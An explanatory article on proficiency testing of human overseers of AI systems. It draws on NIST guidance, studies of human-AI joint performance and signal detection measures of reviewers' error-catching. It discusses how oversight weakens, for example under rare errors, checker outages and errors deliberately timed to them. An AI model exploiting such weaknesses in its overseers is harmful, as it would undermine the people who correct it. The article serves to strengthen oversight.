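# Proficiency testing of the people who oversee AI systems

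## What is a proficiency test of a human overseer?

An organisation that uses an AI system often assigns a person, the overseer, to read what the system produces, correct or reject what is wrong, and stop the system if necessary. A proficiency test of an overseer is a scored task that shows whether the person can do a specified oversight job to a stated standard. It differs from a capability evaluation, which measures what the AI system can do by itself, and from a study of joint performance, which measures what the person and system produce together.

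In one shift, a nurse might check 300 patient summaries drafted by a language model, approve 294 and send back six. Her manager can count the rejections, but he can't tell whether the model made seven errors or sixty, so she may have caught nearly all of them or only one in ten. Some of the six may also have been correct summaries, in which case she caught even fewer. Doctors will later find a few of the errors she missed. If the manager had mixed in twenty summaries with known errors, he could have estimated the share of errors she catches by the end of the shift.

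Official advice relies on human overseers. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published a draft guide on using AI to assess an organisation's cybersecurity. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, the agency wrote that AI-generated content "should always be reviewed by qualified personnel" before it is used in a decision. This advice depends on the reviewers being qualified, and a proficiency test is one way to find out who is.

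### What an overseer does, and which parts a test can score

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most usable breakdown of the overseer's job. It describes oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, intervenes, and then watches what the intervention did. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, partly in response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require human oversight but give little detail on what it consists of.

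Monitoring can be treated as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. This works only if the cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help has to be feasible at that moment.

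One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist then checks the result. The table shows this case at each step of the loop. The right-hand column applies the steps to testing, which is an inference from the framework.

| Step | In the CT example | Can a test of the person score it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cue is available | The scan and the tool's probability are both on screen in time | No. This belongs to the workplace, and the test has to copy it |
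| The overseer notices it | The radiologist sees a bleed that the tool left unmarked | Yes, with planted errors, meaning known errors that the tester puts into the material |
| The overseer interprets it | She judges that the bleed is real and endangers the patient | Yes, if the test asks for a reason or a severity rating along with the verdict |
| The overseer decides | She overrides the tool | Yes, given a written standard for when to override |
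| The overseer intervenes in time | She corrects the report before the treating doctor acts on it | Partly. A simulation can capture skill and speed, but hardly authority or willingness |

The first row is more difficult than it seems because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, late, or scattered across several systems. If the radiologist misses a bleed because her software shows the tool's verdict but puts the full scan three clicks away, her low score partly reflects the software. Testing her in a quiet room with every image at full size is the opposite mistake, because she doesn't work under those conditions. So a tester has to specify the working conditions first and report the score as applying to those conditions.

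Willingness, the last row, limits what any test can show. In the framework, it includes how much risk a person tolerates and how responsible she feels. Rejecting an output has no consequences in a test, but at work it may delay a patient or irritate a colleague, and Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also note that people are badly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, a weakness that a twenty-minute test would not reveal. A high score therefore shows that someone can catch errors, but not that she will do so at the end of a long shift with a queue building up.

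Testing can also make oversight look better than it is. The same paper warns of an illusion of human control, where an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no real power to prevent it. An overseer who passes a test with top marks but has no way to stop the system would fit that description, and her certificate would make the arrangement harder to criticise.

Overseers also do different jobs, which call for different tests. The radiologist does what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, correcting single outputs before they do harm. A clinical safety officer in the same hospital has a systemic task, watching for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy over weeks, and may never look at an individual scan. A compliance officer checks whether the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties. A test built from single scans with planted errors suits the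 radiologist but is close to useless for the other two, who would need to find a trend in aggregate figures or a breach in a set of records.

The standard for effective oversight also varies. The framework's minimum is handover, where the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the system may be wrong while appearing to work normally. The most demanding standard is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. An employer who writes "able to oversee the system" in a job description hasn't specified which standard applies, and test designers need to know.

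### Where the requirement comes from

NIST's guidance is the clearest official source for the idea that organisations should test operators, and keep those tests separate from tests of the system. NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each of which is divided into categories and subcategories. Under subcategory MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners, along with the relevant technical standards and certifications.

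Read literally, that sentence covers only "processes", so a hospital could satisfy it by writing a training policy, reviewing the policy every year and keeping records of both, without ever scoring a nurse's performance.

The agency's companion playbook is more concrete. Its chapter on this function, NIST's *Map*, suggests under MAP 3.4 that organisations identify the skills operators need, develop certification procedures for operating a system within a defined context of use, test under conditions similar to deployment, and track how operators fare. The chapter also prompts organisations to document how they assess whether staff have the necessary skills, training, resources and domain knowledge, but leaves the method to them. NIST expects that experts such as physicians, who bring their knowledge of medicine to an AI system, will mostly not need a background in machine learning. On that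 view, a test for the nurse should contain many faulty patient summaries, and questions about how language models work would be irrelevant.

The explicit mention of tests came in July 2024, in a supplement on generative AI (GAI), meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, adds six suggested actions to MAP 3.4. The fourth, MP-3.4-004, reads in full: "Delineate human proficiency tests from tests of GAI capabilities." The entry gives no method, so an organisation has to choose the number of test items, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the retesting interval itself. This may be partly because the science of AI measurement is generally immature, as NIST acknowledges elsewhere in the profile.

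"Delineate" presumably means at least a separate task, score and report, so that nobody offers a model's benchmark results as evidence about the people who check it. A pilot study that NIST (2025) described is clearly a test of software, because it evaluates how well AI models imitate human writing and how well detection software spots the imitation. Other tests are harder to classify, because people often judge a system's output as part of measuring its performance. The profile itself lists human oversight among the methods for assessing whether a model's output is accurate. If nobody has checked how many errors the human judges miss, the accuracy figure they produce for the model will be too high by an unknown amount.

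None of the neighbouring actions quite describes a proficiency test of an overseer. MP-3.4-003 recommends certification programmes that test proficiency in managing the risks of generative AI and in interpreting content provenance (where content came from and who or what altered it). The first two of the six actions cover similar ground. One is to check whether operators understand the origin of content, and the other is to add digital content transparency to existing training. This emphasis is probably because the public working group behind NIST's profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. A nurse with such a certificate could know which model wrote a summary and still miss a wrong dose in it.

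Under MP-3.4-005, organisations should continuously monitor the outcomes of "human-GAI configurations". This measures joint performance, which is well worth doing, but it can hide a decline in the overseer's performance. If fewer wrong summaries reach the wards after an update, the model may have improved while the nurse grew careless. Under MP-3.4-006, operators help to prototype and test the system, including in crisis scenarios, but nobody scores the operators themselves.

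All of this guidance is due for revision, but the revision has been slow. NIST says that a new version of the framework is in progress and that the playbook will follow it. No revised framework had appeared by early October 2026, so the 2023 and 2024 texts still stand. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, was last changed on 30 September 2026. It still lists the framework under its old name, along with a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure. (The page has this title because an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as NIST summarises it, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None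 of these deletions directly concerns operator proficiency, but the certification action may be more likely to change than the rest, since the profile lists it under "Information Integrity", a heading that is largely about misinformation.

### The terms

The profile ties MP-3.4-004 to only one of the twelve risks it describes, "Human-AI Configuration". Under this heading, NIST includes several ways in which people and AI systems work badly together, such as automation bias, over-reliance, misplaced anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement. It also includes the reverse problem, algorithmic aversion, where an expert refuses good advice because it came from a machine. Someone who rejected everything would get full marks on a test that counted only missed errors, so the test must also deduct points for aversion.

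Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated aid. In one form, a person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts the aid's false alarm. In the other, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses an unmarked bleed.

Over-trust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is, and over-reliance is accepting outputs that the person should have rejected. The profile uses "automation bias" for both, describing people who over-rely on generative AI and people who wrongly think its content better than content from other sources. Either can occur without the other. A reviewer with fifteen seconds per summary may think poorly of the model and still approve nearly everything, while a colleague who thinks the model infallible may check every line because the rules require it. A questionnaire might detect the colleague's mistaken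 belief, but only a record of what people accept and reject will reveal the reviewer's over-reliance, which is what lets errors through.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a system, and anthropomorphic cues are design features that encourage it. NIST advises organisations to track these cues in their interfaces, such as human images and mentions of human feelings. Vocabulary can also encourage anthropomorphism. Some people who commented on NIST's profile objected that even "hallucination", the common word for a model's confident falsehoods, implies that software has a mind.

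A test score is useful only if the test is reliable and valid. A test is reliable if the same person would get much the same score on another day, with another set of items or another marker. The textbook model splits an observed score *X* into a true score *T* and random error *E*, so that *X* = *T* + *E*. It defines reliability as Var(*T*)/Var(*X*), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. Short tests tend to be unreliable. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors in the long run and takes a test with ten planted errors, all equally hard to spot. By chance alone, she will catch five or fewer about 15% of the time and nine or more about 15% of the time, so two equally skilled people can easily fall on opposite sides of a pass mark.

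A test is valid if its score supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. A quiz on how neural networks work could be highly reliable and still be almost useless for identifying who notices a wrong dose. A test with planted errors can have the same problem if those errors are cruder than the ones the model really makes. A test is therefore valid only for a particular use, and it can stop being valid when the work changes. In MAP 3.5, the subcategory on oversight, NIST tells organisations to evaluate their oversight practices "for validity and reliability" and to retest after extensive changes. The advice is about practices, but it also applies fairly well to people. If the hospital switches to a new model that makes rarer and subtler mistakes, the nurse's old score measures her skill at finding errors that no longer occur.

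## Why can a test of the AI system not show whether its overseer is competent?

Suppose the hospital switches to a new model. The old model got 50 of its last 1,000 summaries wrong. The nurse caught 40% of those errors, so 30 got through. The new model gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong. Because errors are now rare, the nurse pays less attention and catches only 10% of them, so nine get through. The wards receive less than a third as many faulty summaries as before, but the nurse is only a quarter as likely to notice any given error.

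In general, the number of errors that get through is *N* × *e* × (1 − *h*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the system's error rate and *h* is the overseer's hit rate, the share of errors she flags. Counting faulty summaries on the wards gives only this total, which very different values of *e* and *h* can produce. Nine per thousand could also come from a model that is wrong 3% of the time and a nurse who catches 70% of its errors. Testing the model gives the manager *e* but no information about *h*.

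### Three measurements

The manager could measure the model, the nurse, or the two together. Each measurement needs its own sample and pass mark, and each goes out of date for different reasons.

| | System alone | Overseer alone | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester samples | Inputs like those the system will meet at work | People who will do the job, and outputs whose errors the tester already knows | People using the system on real or realistic cases |
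| What counts as a pass | An error rate below a stated limit | A hit rate above one limit and a false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs wrongly flagged) below another | An error rate in the final, checked output below a stated limit |
| What makes the result expire | A new model, or a new kind of input | Loss of practice, a new interface, or a model that makes different errors | Any of these, or a change in workload |

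If the hospital redesigns the review screen without changing the model, its evaluation of the model still holds, but the nurse's score and the joint figure are out of date. The pass marks can also conflict. With a limit of ten faulty summaries per thousand, the new arrangement passes and the old one fails, even though the nurse in the new arrangement is worse and would fail any sensible test.

A test of the "overseer alone" still has to include some of the system's work, because the overseer's job is to check it. The tester chooses those outputs in advance, so every candidate faces the same errors and a difference in scores reflects the people. In most experiments on people and AI, by contrast, "human alone" means that the person does the task without AI, as when a radiologist reads a scan herself. That ability presumably helps her check an AI's reading, but checking is a different skill.

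### The crossed design

The cleanest way to separate the three is a crossed design, in which the same people work on the same cases with and without the system, and the system also works on those cases alone. Because the people and cases stay the same, an easy batch of cases or an unusually able group cannot be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The main difficulty is that people may recognise a case the second time they see it, so researchers space out the sessions and vary the order.

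Radiology has a large public dataset of this kind. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions in three experiments. In one, 33 radiologists each judged 60 cases with and without the AI, and with and without the patient's history, in separate sessions. The other two experiments are weaker. In one, 35 radiologists read 50 cases unaided and then read them again with the AI, so the second look could explain any gain. In the other, 159 radiologists read different cases in the two conditions. Across all three experiments, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it.

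A tester can mistake a radiologist's recovery from a bad day for help from the AI. Suppose a radiologist who is normally right 80% of the time scores 70% unaided on a bad day, then her usual 80% with an AI that adds nothing. If the tester uses the 70% both as her baseline and to calculate her gain, she looks like a weak reader whom the AI helped a lot. Martin avoided this by computing each radiologist's baseline from all her cases except the one on which he measured the gain.

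Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy about equally well, those who were one standard deviation more accurate without the AI still gained about 0.7 percentage points less from using it. A hospital that ranked its radiologists by how much the AI improved their results would therefore tend to put the weaker readers at the top.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared two language models working alone, people working alone and people chatting with one of the models. All were tested on the same 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Some users had to answer each question themselves before they could consult the model on it, which allows a before-and-after comparison for the same person. When the models worked alone, the stronger one, GPT-4o, scored 25 percentage points higher than the weaker one,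 Llama-3.1-8b. With users involved, the gap shrank to 9 points for people who went straight to the model and 5 points for those who answered first.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict how often users would get each question right with the AI's help. The model's solo accuracy correlated with the joint accuracy at only about 0.45, but they would have expected at least 0.88 if the two measured the same thing. Adding the accuracy of people working alone raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Both models are old and the users were paid online workers, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hospital. But if a model's solo score predicts joint results this badly, it is an even worse guide to one person's skill.

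### Estimating one person's ability

Comparing people's raw scores is unfair if some of them got harder items. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) deal with this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* by using item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest such model, the log-odds that person *i* gets item *j* right are *θᵢ* − *bⱼ*, where *θᵢ* is the person's ability and *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty. One way to include AI assistance in the model is to give each person a second ability, *κᵢ*, that replaces *θᵢ* on items they answer with the system's help. If *κᵢ* were *θᵢ* plus the same constant for everyone, a second test would be pointless, because whoever did best alone would also do best with the AI.

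They fitted their own, more elaborate Bayesian model to data from 667 people solving reasoning problems. They found that solo and collaborative ability are distinct and can be estimated separately. People who were good at inferring what others know did better with the AI, but no better alone. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, and people of lower ability gained the most.

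This is useful evidence that a person's solo score can't stand in for her score with a system. But "collaborative ability" isn't the same as skill in oversight. Riedl and Weidmann reward correct final answers, so someone who copied everything from a strong model would score well without ever catching an error. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) makes the related point that comparing people with and without AI doesn't show whether the AI added to their work or replaced it. To estimate oversight skill this way, a tester would need to include enough items on which the AI was known to be wrong and score them separately.

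### What people and AI achieve together

The best-known summary of joint performance is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They included only experiments that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two combined. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

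Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to an overseer's position.

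An example from Vaccaro and colleagues shows that a joint score is weak evidence of how well people detect errors. In the same experimental set-up, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds, but 55% alone and 69% with it on the reviews. The researchers suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

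Arithmetic supports only part of that. On the birds, people recovered 17 of the 27 points the AI lost, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. On the reviews, the scores fit people who corrected none of the AI's errors equally as well as people who corrected every error but also overturned about 42% of its right answers. Only a record of individual decisions would show whether they were far too trusting or far too suspicious.

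Later evidence mostly agrees with the 2024 result. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the meta-analysis team's follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), again found a loss. It used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35).

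The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten comparisons included the AI working alone. The other comparisons can show that people do better with AI, but not whether the people contributed anything. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline may also have made mistakes. They checked a sample of only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

The same pattern has appeared recently in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, the doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

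These averages may be too pessimistic about trained overseers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on participants' answers. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback. This is weak evidence, because neither estimate is credibly different from zero and no study varied feedback experimentally. But it suggests that much of the literature measured people who were new to the tool. A nurse who has used the same model for a year, and has heard back from the wards about its mistakes, may do better, but only testing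 that nurse would show whether this is so.

### Tests that resemble a proficiency test

Readers can easily mistake several common kinds of study for evidence about overseers, because these studies give people a task, score the result and mention AI in their titles.

In a human baseline on a benchmark, people answer the same questions as a model so that readers can judge whether its score is high. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any differences from the model's test. Suppose that pharmacists score 80% on a set of dosing questions and a model scores 90%. The pharmacists never saw the model's answers, so nobody knows how many of its wrong answers they would have approved. The pharmacist who will check the model's work may also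 be much better or worse than the group's average.

An uplift trial comes closer, because its participants use AI. Researchers give AI to some people at random and compare their results with those of the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups had the internet, and one also had leading language models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the benefit of access at about 1.4-fold, with a wide range of uncertainty (0.74 to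 2.62).

The trial measures how access to AI affects a group of novices. Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced incorrect sequences and reagents, and that participants with models requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without. This could mean that the models were unhelpful but users noticed their mistakes, or that the models were helpful but users missed their mistakes. To tell which happened, someone would have to go through the chat logs, mark each wrong answer and count how often the participant rejected it. That count would measure oversight skill, which the trial was not designed to do.

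NIST's ARIA programme is the most confusing case, because it comes from the agency that told organisations to keep the two kinds of test apart. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of testing: scripted prompts, attacks by human testers, and field tests in which people use an application more or less as they would at home. The plan calls people's interactions with the applications the "main sensor" of the evaluation, and these interactions are used to score the application, not the people. A disclaimer adds that ARIA is "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes".

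Even so, one of the plan's research questions for the field tests is whether people perceive the harmful information they encounter, which is close to what a proficiency test measures. The pilot collected some relevant data from trained annotators, who judged the dialogues, and from field testers, who filled in questionnaires about the same applications. In NIST's (2025) example results, one application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. The field testers' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0 out of 10, while the annotators' judgments about broken rules in the field tests produced 3.26.

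The testers may have missed spoilers, which is easy to do when you haven't seen the series. But the annotators also counted withholding harmless information as a violation, so the testers may have been right. ARIA combines both figures into a single score for the application, which can be calculated without finding out which explanation is correct, whereas a test of the testers would start from the disagreement between them and the annotators.

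### Is joint performance all that matters?

A serious objection to assessing the overseer separately from the AI system is that people and AI systems mostly work together, so we could measure only what they achieve together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, criticise the field's focus on what AI can do autonomously. Riedl and Weidmann write that what matters is how much smarter AI makes the team, regardless of how smart it is on its own. The same argument could apply to the nurse, since nine faulty summaries are better for patients than 30, whether the nurse or the model deserves the credit.

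The objection is right when the hospital is choosing between two tools under stable conditions, and it should buy the new model. But if a faulty update pushes the new model's error rate back up to 5%, the nurse who catches 10% will let through 45 errors per thousand, where she used to let through 30. The manager could not have foreseen this from the joint figure of nine. He also can't assume that people will make up for a system's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested human-AI teams on three difficult tasks, with examples unlike those the AI had learned from, and found that the teams did no better than the AI alone.

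How well people and an AI system perform together may not show how well the people would perform if the system failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff review work with an automated checker, and which decides how much to spend on keeping them in practice. A better checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In the paper's numerical illustration, staff with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while it works, and staff with the worst detect 86.8%. On the day the checker first fails, those with the best checker detect 21.5%, and those with the worst detect 75.0%. A test of staff and checker together before the failure would therefore rank the two organisations in the wrong order for that day.

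These numbers come from a theoretical model with assumed costs, and the model also gives the objection some support. On these numbers, the organisation with the better checker would let through fewer errors overall unless outages took up nearly a fifth of its time, even if its staff regained no skill during them. In the model they do regain skill, and the gap narrows to six points within ten periods. So an organisation that cares only about the average, and can tolerate a bad week, may reasonably let unaided skill decline. One that keeps human reviewers specifically as a fallback can't, because it pays them to catch errors during outages. It needs to test them with the checker switched off, especially if someone can time errors to coincide with an outage.

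Even a manager who accepts the objection has a practical reason to test the nurse. To know the joint result, he has to find the errors that got through. After the switch, the roughly 1,000 approved summaries contain nine errors. A doctor who carefully rechecks 200 of them should expect to find about two errors, and there is a 13% chance that she will find none. If the manager instead planted 20 errors and the nurse flagged only two, he would see within a shift that she had almost stopped checking.

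## How is an overseer's skill at catching errors measured?

If a manager plants 20 errors in the AI output that a nurse checks during a shift, he can measure her hit rate, the share of those errors she catches. But she could catch all 20 by flagging everything, so he also needs her false-alarm rate, the share of correct output she flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, combines the two rates into a measure of skill.

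### Sensitivity and the response criterion

When an output is wrong, a reviewer can flag it (a hit) or approve it (a miss). When it is correct, she can flag it (a false alarm) or approve it (a correct rejection).

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs. Each reviewer's counts of hits and false alarms are then also percentage rates.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
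| Hits | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 45 |
| Correct rejections | 80 | 55 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.58 |

B catches more errors, but she also rejects nearly half of the correct work. To find out who is better at telling wrong from right, the theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, which corresponds to a point on a scale. Correct outputs vary in how right they look, so their points spread out in a bell curve. Wrong outputs produce a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. The reviewer flags whatever lies above a cut-off, her response criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

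*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. For A, *d*′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. For B, it is 1.28 − (−0.13), or about 1.41. Someone who guesses has a *d*′ of 0, however many outputs she flags.

The usual measure of the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. A's is zero, so she has no bias toward either flagging or accepting outputs. B's is negative, which means she needs less evidence before she flags something. If A were as quick to flag as B, and wrongly rejected 45% of correct outputs, she would catch 94% of the errors, compared with B's 90%. If B had A's false-alarm rate of 20%, she would catch only 71%. B's higher hit rate therefore comes entirely from her readiness to flag, which a manager can probably change with an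 instruction. Raising her sensitivity would take training or better tools.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a much worse measure. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a person who approves everything without reading it is 98% accurate. Reviewer A, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, would be 80% accurate. Out of 1,000 outputs, she would catch 16 of the 20 errors and wrongly reject 196 correct ones. To maximize accuracy, someone with A's sensitivity would have to flag so rarely that she caught only about 7% of the errors, which would make her 98.1% accurate. A bonus for accuracy would therefore pay reviewers to approve nearly everything.

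A's criterion would create a lot of work in practice, because someone has to deal with those 196 false alarms. How many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more error depends on how much harm a missed error does, which no test of the reviewer can determine.

### A pass mark from a detection target

Gan and Gan run the formula in reverse to get a pass mark. The organisation first decides what share of errors its overseers must catch, 1 − *ε*, and what share of correct outputs it can afford to have wrongly flagged, *α*. The lowest sensitivity that achieves both is

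*d*′\* = *z*(1 − *α*) + *z*(1 − *ε*)

The table gives the pass marks that follow from some possible targets.

| Share of errors to catch | *d*′ needed at 5% false alarms | *d*′ needed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 2.93 | 2.12 |
| 99% | 3.97 | 3.17 |

Reviewer A just meets the 80% target if the organisation tolerates 20% false alarms. If it tolerates only 5%, she would catch only about 52% of errors. Passing a reviewer on *d*′ also means assuming that she sets her criterion where the organisation wants it. Someone with a *d*′ of 2.93 who rarely flags anything will miss far more than 10% of errors, so a tester should report hit and false-alarm rates with *d*′.

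When a reviewer uses an automated checker, the same model can separate their contributions. If the two sources of evidence are independent and the reviewer combines them well, their *d*′² values add up. In Gan and Gan's simulated organisation, staff detect 50.0% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases. These rates correspond to *d*′ values of 1.645 and 2.993, whose squares are 2.71 and 8.96. The checker contributes the difference, 6.25. People with no training for the task would have 0.25, so expertise contributes the remaining 2.46 of the staff's 2.71.

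To detect 90% of errors without the checker, up from 50%, the organisation's staff would need an expertise of 8.31. That is about 3.4 times what they have, even though the detection rate would less than double. As a stopgap, the organisation could let the false-alarm rate rise to 20%, and the same staff would then detect 78.9% of errors with no extra training.

The tester can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If its own *d*′² is 6.25 but the staff gain only 3 from using it, either the checker and the staff detect many of the same things or the staff are using it badly, for instance by deferring to it when it is wrong. A checker that gives only a pass or fail, without a confidence level, will also cause some shortfall.

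These calculations depend on assumptions that can fail, such as that the two bell curves have the same width. A tester can check this by asking reviewers how sure they are of each verdict, which yields several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one. Plotted in *z* units, the pairs should lie on a line with a slope of one. If they don't, Gan and Gan recommend an index that allows for unequal widths. Hofer found systematic departures from the standard model when airport screeners looked for bombs in X-ray images. The results better fitted a theory in which an image either triggers a detection or doesn't, with no sliding scale in between. Hofer recommends reporting *d*′ together with A′, a measure that doesn't assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. Reviewer A has an A′ of 0.88 and reviewer B 0.83, so A still ranks above B.

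Independence is probably the assumption most likely to fail in an office or a hospital. If the nurse and the checker rely on the same outdated list of drug doses, they will overlook the same errors. Testing the nurse with the checker switched off won't reveal this, because she will still be using the list. The model also treats detection as a single skill, but a nurse may be excellent at spotting wrong doses and poor at noticing a missing allergy. In that case, each skill needs its own test and pass mark. *d*′ doesn't measure speed, so a tester has to time the reviewer separately if an error caught late is as bad as one missed.

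### How large a test has to be

With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of *d*′ for the staff in this example is about 0.25, according to Gan and Gan. If their true *d*′ is 1.645, their measured *d*′ could easily fall anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14. At a 5% false-alarm rate, those two values correspond to catching 31% and 69% of errors.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the correct cases. A false-alarm rate of 5% on 100 cases means five false alarms, and a difference of one or two changes *z* a lot. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, and correct outputs are usually much easier to collect than errors.

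This evidence is too weak to tell Reviewers A and B apart. Their *d*′ values differ by 0.28, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.29. For a difference of that size to be twice its standard error, each would have to review roughly 450 wrong and 450 correct outputs. A test of 200 cases can tell a clearly competent reviewer from a clearly incompetent one, but if a manager uses it to rank staff, the order will mostly reflect luck.

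Perfect scores are also a problem on very short tests, because *z*(1) is infinite and *d*′ can't be calculated. A common remedy is to replace a hit rate of 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of wrong outputs. A nurse who catches 20 out of 20 is then scored at 97.5%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 at 99.5%. If their false-alarm rates are the same, the second nurse's *d*′ is about 0.6 higher only because her test was longer.

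### Why people miss rare errors

Half the outputs that A and B checked were wrong. At work, the share is usually far lower, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Professionals face even lower rates. In North American breast screening, for example, radiologists can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

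People miss more targets when targets are rare, and a recent meta-analysis suggests that this is mostly because they want more evidence before reporting one, not because they get bored and see less. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that appeared either rarely (in 1–30% of trials) or about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed on average (*g* = 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

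A shift like this can make a good reviewer miss most errors. Suppose A's sensitivity stays at 1.68, but after a few weeks of nearly faultless summaries she flags only 2% of correct outputs, down from 20%. Her hit rate then falls from 80% to about 36%.

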